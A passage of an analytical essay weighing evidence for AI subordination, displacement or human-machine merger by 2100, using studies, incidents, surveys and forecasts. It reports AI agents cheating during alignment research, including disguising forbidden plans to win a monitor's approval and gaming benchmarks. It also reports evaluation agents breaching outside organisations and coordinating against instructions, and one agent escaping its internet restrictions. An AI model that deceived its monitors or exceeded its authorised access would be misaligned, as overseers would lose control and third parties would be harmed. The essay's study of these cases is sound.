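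Each agent read earlier research and wrote a description of its method before seeing any results. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the small model on one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. The rules also barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers, using test material or significantly damaging the small model's general abilities.

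According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained models on almost every fault.

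The agents also beat human researchers, though the contest favoured the agents. Chen and Wen's team collected ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. On all seven faults these people worked on, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get that far. But only the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal there at only 20%.

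Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. In other cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some agents assigned to correct deception and reward hacking in other models therefore engaged in both themselves. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and the monitor relied partly on reading their reasoning.

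In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is closer to what Plan A would need, because a weaker system improved a stronger one. But the difference in strength was small, with the two models scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. A long chain of such steps would have to work before people could rely on this method for a system far beyond human ability, and an error at one step could pass to the next.

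*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how such errors might go unnoticed. Much alignment research relies on hard-to-check judgements, so the work could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents spot. Even if no agent was trying to sabotage the research, people could become confident that the next system was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues accept that these mistakes differ from faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they restrict their claims to the measurable faults. Their success was somewhat more likely if the subordination forecast is right, at least if people are to keep control in the way Plan A proposes. It was also quite likely if the displacement forecast is right, because the dangerous faults would then be the ones that nobody had a benchmark for.

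### What a person adds to a machine

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human researchers' written ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the results. This matters for the merger scenario, in which the human part has to be worth its cost, and for the subordination scenario, because an employer has less reason to keep a human supervisor whose contribution does not improve the work.

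*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

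| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.53 standard deviations puts the average human-AI pair ahead of about 70% of people working alone, so AI helps people considerably. But the pair still does worse on average than the better partner working alone, so anyone who knew which partner was better would get better results by using only that one.

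In the 2024 analysis, human-machine pairs did better than either the person or the machine alone when the person was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

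If that pattern continues, the prospects for human-machine pairs will worsen as machines improve, because machines will be the better partner at more tasks. Three findings make this less certain. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to its studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 result makes it unlikely that the losses were disappearing, but it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments measured the AI alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people no way to learn from their mistakes. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also found out whether they had been right, and with losses when they did not. Finally, pairs in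 the 2026 analysis did better when person and machine handled different parts of a task than when both attempted all of it.

These associations come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments to test them. They checked the automated analysis by hand for only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to describe models that companies have since replaced.

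Single trials can go out of date quickly. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and allowed AI tools on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI did speed up the work, but the gain was hard to measure because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. That reluctance is a small example of the dependence described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

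The disappointing results from human-machine pairs were less likely if people will merge with machines than if machines will displace them, so the results favor displacement over merger. This evidence is weak, because a person reading advice on a screen is very different from a mind that runs partly on a computer. The experiments also suggest that if people keep machines subordinate by insisting on making each decision themselves, they lose some accuracy wherever the machine is better. They could avoid much of that loss by letting machines make routine decisions and keeping the power to reverse them. None of the experiments tested whether people would notice when they ought to use that power.

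### Agents outside their limits

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In a larger incident between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

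METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They weren't pursuing power for its own sake, but they treated access to someone else's computers as a means to an unrelated end, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. More than half of the copies worked together against instructions, which many displacement scenarios require. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so studies of one model at a time may understate the risk.

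People's responses are also evidence about authority. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed US government sites over the summer. By 25 September OpenAI had said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within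 its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's managers stopped valuable work and withheld a product from sale, so they clearly had final authority over their machines in September 2026. Withholding the product also counts against a simple version of Hendrycks's argument, in which competition always pushes companies to deploy whatever they have. But a company can pause a model's training without the model's cooperation, and this is a much easier test of authority than overruling a system that can resist. The decisions were also voluntary, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

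Late discovery also weakened human control, since people can use their authority only over what they notice. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay did not prevent people from regaining control of these agents, but it might with agents that could do lasting damage in a day.

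Incidents are evidence for displacement, and pauses are evidence for subordination. Suppose someone thinks a year with incidents like these was 90% likely under displacement and 60% likely under subordination. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of displacement. Suppose she also thinks that, once the incidents had happened, pauses like these were 40% likely under displacement and 60% likely under subordination. That gives a second ratio of two-thirds. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the whole episode leaves her odds unchanged. Someone who reads only about the incidents, or only about the pauses, will shift their odds too far.

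Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies involved, which choose what to disclose and when. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, because the victim announced it first and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. Nobody can say how many incidents remain undisclosed. A rise in reported incidents could mean worse behaviour, more agents at work or greater openness.

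### Who has a brain implant, and what it does

Despite talk of human-machine merger, few people have a direct connection between brain and computer. *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), published in November by the Chinese trade site 科技区角, reported that about 120 people in China had carried an implant for more than a month and still had it. It also listed 21 participants in Neuralink's trials as of January 2026 and 10 people with a device from the American company Synchron as of November 2025. The total is about 150, though the dates differ and it leaves out volunteers in university research.

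Counts also depend on what qualifies as an implant or a trial. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with broader criteria that found 214 patients. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* puts the worldwide total only in the hundreds. These figures exclude implants that stimulate the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, which are much more common, and cochlear implants for hearing, which connect to a nerve outside the brain.

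The implants are medical devices for people who can't move or speak because of a spinal injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. In March 2026 China approved a device called NEO for people with spinal injuries in the neck, and its maker says no regulator had approved an implanted brain-computer interface before. It reads signals from the surface of the brain's covering and drives an air-powered glove that closes the patient's hand. Surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial operation on 13 July, according to Global Times' *Shanghai hospital completes China's first commercial BCI surgery*. Patients in the hospital's study had to train for six hours a day for over a month before they improved significantly. By November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for NEO.

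At their best, brain implants let people control a computer about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the average for a mouse user. Several participants have reached that range and one has exceeded it. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The Chinese company StairMed claims 380 bits a minute, or about 6.3 a second, in Global Times' *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*. StairMed says its patients now match or surpass people using their hands, but its figure is below the range Neuralink gives for a mouse. The two companies may measure speed differently. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another trial, in which a participant typed 22 words a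 minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Before that, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go, and he has since gone back to studying. In the magazine profile *The Merge*, Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg and presents the implant as a way to fuse AI into the brain.

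That description overstates what the device does. Software decodes the movement Arbaugh intends and sends it to a computer, as a hand and a mouse would. The computer does none of his thinking, and he takes in its output through his eyes. In Kurzweil's scenario, people think partly with external hardware, which requires a lot of information to flow into the brain as well as out of it. Present implants mostly carry information out, at best about as fast as Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour. A healthy person can already use a mouse, so they would gain almost nothing from an implant that replaces one.

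Medical implants on this scale were likely in every scenario, because paralysed people need them. No implant yet makes a healthy person think faster, and this absence was slightly less likely if merger arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't. If the probabilities are 85% and 95% (again illustrative), somebody who gave merger a 10% chance should now give it 9%. With more than seven decades left, stronger evidence in either direction would be surprising.

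### Jobs, research and power

Employment data bear on the gradual kind of displacement, in which people lose influence because others no longer need their work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of the work AI can do. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The gap persisted among workers within the same firm, so troubles at particular companies are a less likely explanation. It was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace work instead of assisting it.

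Their August 2026 update puts young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, using "displacement" in the economist's sense of lost jobs. Beginners may suffer first because they do more of the routine, well-documented work that AI has learned from text, while older colleagues rely on experience nobody has written down.

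Other researchers have found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They ruled out an average effect of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. Critics of the Stanford study also note that technology companies might have cut back on beginners even without AI, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

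The findings conflict less than they seem, because a large change in a small group barely shows in a national average. For example, if young people in the most exposed jobs made up 1% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.2%. The Danish study also covers workers of all ages in a country with different labour laws, and its data end before AI agents became common. The cause of the American gap remains uncertain, and more years of data will help identify it only if the competing causes fade.

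Even clear evidence that AI caused job losses would do little to show which of the three scenarios is more likely, because people can lose their jobs and keep their political power. Payroll records don't measure whether governments still respond to them. Job losses on the present scale are likely under all three scenarios and under "AI as Normal Technology", in which people move to other work. More relevant evidence would include a fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, while laws increasingly diverge from what most voters want.

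Anthropic's index of AI research and development estimates what share of the company's own research work Claude leads. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Whoever does this research shapes the next generation of machines, so a company could give up more control by handing it to AI than by replacing its customer-service staff.

The index has several weaknesses. Anthropic defines its categories, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company also has an interest in a high figure, which helps advertise its product, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. People supervise the work that the index counts as led by Claude, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude makes the decisions. A person would count as a supervisor whether they approved a plan in ten seconds or spent a day looking for its flaws.

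The rapid rise makes a lasting plateau somewhat less likely, but it barely favours displacement over subordination. To compare those two scenarios, forecasters would need Anthropic to report how often its staff reject or reverse Claude's proposals, how often the staff turn out to be right, and whether either figure is falling as Claude's share of the work grows.

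## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Researchers cannot yet test a machine that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but they can ask people what they expect once such machines exist. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction websites have all produced probabilities that can be mistaken for forecasts of the three endings, but few of the questions match an ending. In some cases, changing the wording of a question moves the typical answer by decades.

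### When AI researchers expect superior machines

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

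The latest round ran in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the main figures. For each round, the table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
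|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date.

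In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it. This can't explain the answers, because respondents were told to ignore adoption.

Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some people gave the years in which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

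This difference matters a lot for a forecast about 2100, because the subordination scenario requires superior machines. The 2023 answers about tasks imply that such machines will more likely than not exist by mid-century, while the answers about occupations imply that they more likely than not won't exist by 2100. The 2024 round moved the date for occupations to 2098, but that was still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

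### What they expect afterwards

In 2023 all respondents also had to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. Nearly half of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

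None of the survey's five outcomes corresponds to a single scenario. An extremely good future could be one in which people command the machines, have merged with them, or live under their kind rule. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how likely machines are to remain subordinate, although journalists might easily read respondents' optimism as confidence that people will stay in charge.

In another question, closer to displacement, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives the 2023 results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would produce the same median and mean. Headlines that report either figure can be accurate and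 still leave readers with very different impressions.

AI Impacts asked other people a version of the question that named a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome, so this version should have produced lower answers, but 51% of people gave it at least a 10% probability, compared with 47% for the general question. Chance could explain a difference of that size, since different people answered. For a third version, limited to the next 100 years, the figure was 41%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the survey partly on the ground that several wordings produced similar answers, and they were similar compared with the 69-year gap between the answers about dates.

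In the 2024 round, the median for the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

Answers to the question could overstate the probability of displacement, because it also covers extinction through people's misuse of AI, which belongs in the remainder. They could also understate it, because a respondent who expects machines to rule a healthy and contented population might not call that "severe" disempowerment, and might even count it among the extremely good outcomes. Nobody has asked enough follow-up questions to establish which effect is larger.

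The answers also depend on who responds. Only about 10% of the people invited in 2024 responded, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. In a self-selected audience at Harvard, the typical answer to a slightly altered question was about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%. Palisade Research, the organisation behind the interviews, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

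People can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In 2024, 83% of researchers thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In the 2023 round, researchers also estimated the chance that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power, which the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%.

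### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know how the technology works but may not be especially good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together experts and *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about short-term events. From June to October they forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accurate near-term forecasts and for persuasive written arguments.

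By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The expert figure is imprecise because few AI experts took part. Grace and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% for it. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that this standard is very hard to meet, since even a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors on remote islands. He suggests that participants may have ranked AI as the greatest extinction threat because it could hunt survivors down. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The definition also excludes most kinds of displacement, such as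 machines keeping a million people in reserves or humans gradually losing influence.

A separate question asked whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median forecasts were 12% among experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for this catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought such a catastrophe was to cause extinction, about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

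Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap, possibly because people did not take the other side seriously enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a follow-up in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed strongly worked together for several weeks. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, even though members spent many hours on each other's arguments.

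Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so expectations about capability did not explain the gap either. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and to people's ability to notice problems and respond. They also wanted strong evidence before accepting a claim as extreme as the end of humanity. The concerned group thought that experience with earlier technologies was a poor guide to machines with goals of their own. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether people would stay in control of machines more capable than themselves.

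The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. So even if they are all willing to learn, they may still disagree almost as much in 2030.

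The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement about 2100 may therefore be about timing, though the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes.

In 2025, the institute scored the tournament's near-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

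### The expert panel

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Nearly all the forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) fell far short of AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and reporting only a single median hides both.

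The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median forecast gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who accepts both expert figures would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

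Superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's software tasks. They thought AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction. The people and dates differ, but this mix of faster expected progress and less worry about extinction fits the follow-up study, in which the people who doubted catastrophe were not sceptical about AI's capabilities.

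The panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the first report seemed to give the rapid one a 23% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matches reality best. This differs from a 23% chance that the rapid scenario wins the vote, because if everyone were certain that the panel would split 23% for rapid, 50% for moderate and 27% for slow, the rapid scenario would have no chance of winning.

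The panel has also forecast how rapid progress would affect people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Amodei expects similar benefits in his essay about obedient machines, but a benevolent machine government could deliver them too, so the forecasts do not favour subordination over displacement.

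Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an earlier wave with questions about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and about the decline of democracy in the ten largest economies. Most people would survive a catastrophe at that threshold and might keep control of their machines, so it need not lead to displacement. The democracy question concerns which people would hold power if machines stayed subordinate.

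### The five worlds on Metaculus and Manifold

The platform questions based on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds come closest to covering every possible future at once. The table gives values from a July 2025 copy of the Metaculus question, the Manifold question described earlier, and two copies of *Which AI future will we get?*, a second Manifold question. The headings for those two copies include the number of traders so that readers can tell them apart.

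| World | Ending | Metaculus, 2050 | Manifold, first question, 2150 | Manifold, second question, 55 traders, 2150 | Manifold, second question, 69 traders, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI has little impact | Remainder | 11.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama: great advances, civilisation continues | Subordination or remainder | 27.1% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: great harm, civilisation continues | Subordination or remainder | 24.7% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
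| Singularia: AIs act as benevolent gods | Displacement | 20% | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse: AI causes extinction or similar | Displacement | 16.5% | 7% | 9% | 30% |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia count as subordination only if the machines exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, which is unclear from either label. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are easier to classify as displacement, and together they total 36.5% on Metaculus. On the second Manifold question, that total rose from 43% to 49% between the two copies, while the chance of extinction rose from 9% to 30%. Traders mostly moved their bets from Singularia, where machines rule kindly, to Paperclipalypse, where they kill everyone.

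These totals are weak evidence. The Manifold question had 55 traders in one copy and 69 in the other, all using play money, so a handful of people could have caused the swing. Its creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's probabilities as a guide in deciding the outcome. A trader who raises a world's market probability therefore also makes the question more likely to resolve to that world. Metaculus had more forecasters, and its figures were steadier. An August 2025 copy with 245 forecasters showed Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%, all within three points of the July figures.

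### No forecast of merger

Neither the AI Impacts questions described here nor the tournament's extinction questions cover human-machine merger, and none of the five worlds is a merger scenario. A forecaster who expects merger has to choose the closest world, perhaps Futurama if she sees the merged beings as human or Singularia if she sees them as godlike. Some of the probability assigned to those worlds may therefore belong to merger, but no one can say how much.

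In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, a step in some merger scenarios, would preserve the person or kill them. About 54% leaned towards death and 27% towards survival. These answers are judgements about identity rather than forecasts of whether people will upload themselves, which people could still choose to do even if most philosophers thought it fatal.

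In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists' median estimate for the first emulation of a human brain was around 2125. Grace and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that gives a 50% chance of brain emulation by 2064. The two dates fall on either side of 2100, and neither shows whether composites would then hold final authority.

### Incentives and feedback for 2100

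Long-run questions give people little reason to work hard on their answers. Suppose a market in 2026 sells a contract for 5 cents that pays 1 dollar if displacement has happened by 2100, and a trader has good reason to think the true chance is 10%. She would double her money on average, but over 74 years that is a return of less than 1% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the price can stay wrong even when well-informed people know it is wrong. The creator of the first Manifold question accepts that both 2050 and 2150 are too late for bets made for profit.

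A further problem is that traders who bet correctly on extinction can't collect their winnings, which tends to keep the price of those bets low whatever the risk.

Forecasters would learn little about the accuracy of such small probabilities even if the question resolved immediately. If AI does not cause extinction, the experts' 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% gets about 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the experts' estimate was about eight times as high. A weather forecaster who gives an event a 3% chance every day finds out within a few months whether 0.38% would have been more accurate, but a forecast of human extinction can be tested only once. Sarma and colleagues note that even for the arrival of AGI, there are no resolved forecasts from which to measure calibration.

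The tournament and the panel partly avoid the delay by asking people to predict what other participants will say, which the organisers can check at once. This rewards people for knowing the group's opinion, including its mistakes. A superforecaster whose own estimate was 5%, but who knew that her colleagues would say about 0.4%, would score best by predicting 0.4%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a forecast would change under an investment or treaty. If two governments were considering a treaty like Plan A's, forecasters could estimate the chance of displacement with and without it. They still wouldn't know by 2030 whether they were right about 2100, but they could find out well before then whether the treaty had the early effects they predicted, such as fewer undeclared chips or slower growth in the largest training runs.

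## How earlier long-run forecasts turned out

Many older predictions have reached their target dates, and several researchers have counted how many came true. The counts depend on who judged the predictions, how they divided a text into claims and how generously they treated near misses. Old predictions are still the best direct evidence of how well people foresee technology decades ahead, though they cover some parts of a scenario much better than others.

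### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist who helped invent scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each expert rated every innovation from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one, with 3 for something that might still happen. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that threshold.

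This rule is strict. If six of the eight judges scored a prediction 2 and the other two scored it 3, it would average 2.25 and fail, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. The judges also differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted. They agreed most about specific claims, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

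The four best-rated predictions were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasting and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies in which growing capability and falling cost reinforce each other, because cheaper tools let more people learn and contribute. That supports extrapolating trends in computing, but he drew the lesson after learning which trends had lasted. In 1967 the top speed of aircraft had also been rising for decades, and that trend did not continue.

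Whether 45% is a good result depends on how hard the predictions were at the time. Muehlhauser points out that there is no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same hundred. The result does look poor given how confident Kahn and Wiener were; they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers a softer reading of that remark but leans against it because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations. They put the odds of those between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (17% to 83%), so they must have thought the first hundred more than 83% likely.

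A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, when only 45 of them happen, gets an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener could reply, as modern scenario writers often do, that they had said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil, the leading forecaster of merger, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected human and machine thinking to be merging by 2099. The first two dates have passed, so his predictions for them can be checked.

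Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted independent judges. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people assessed statements for him directly, and a second group did so through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good causes.

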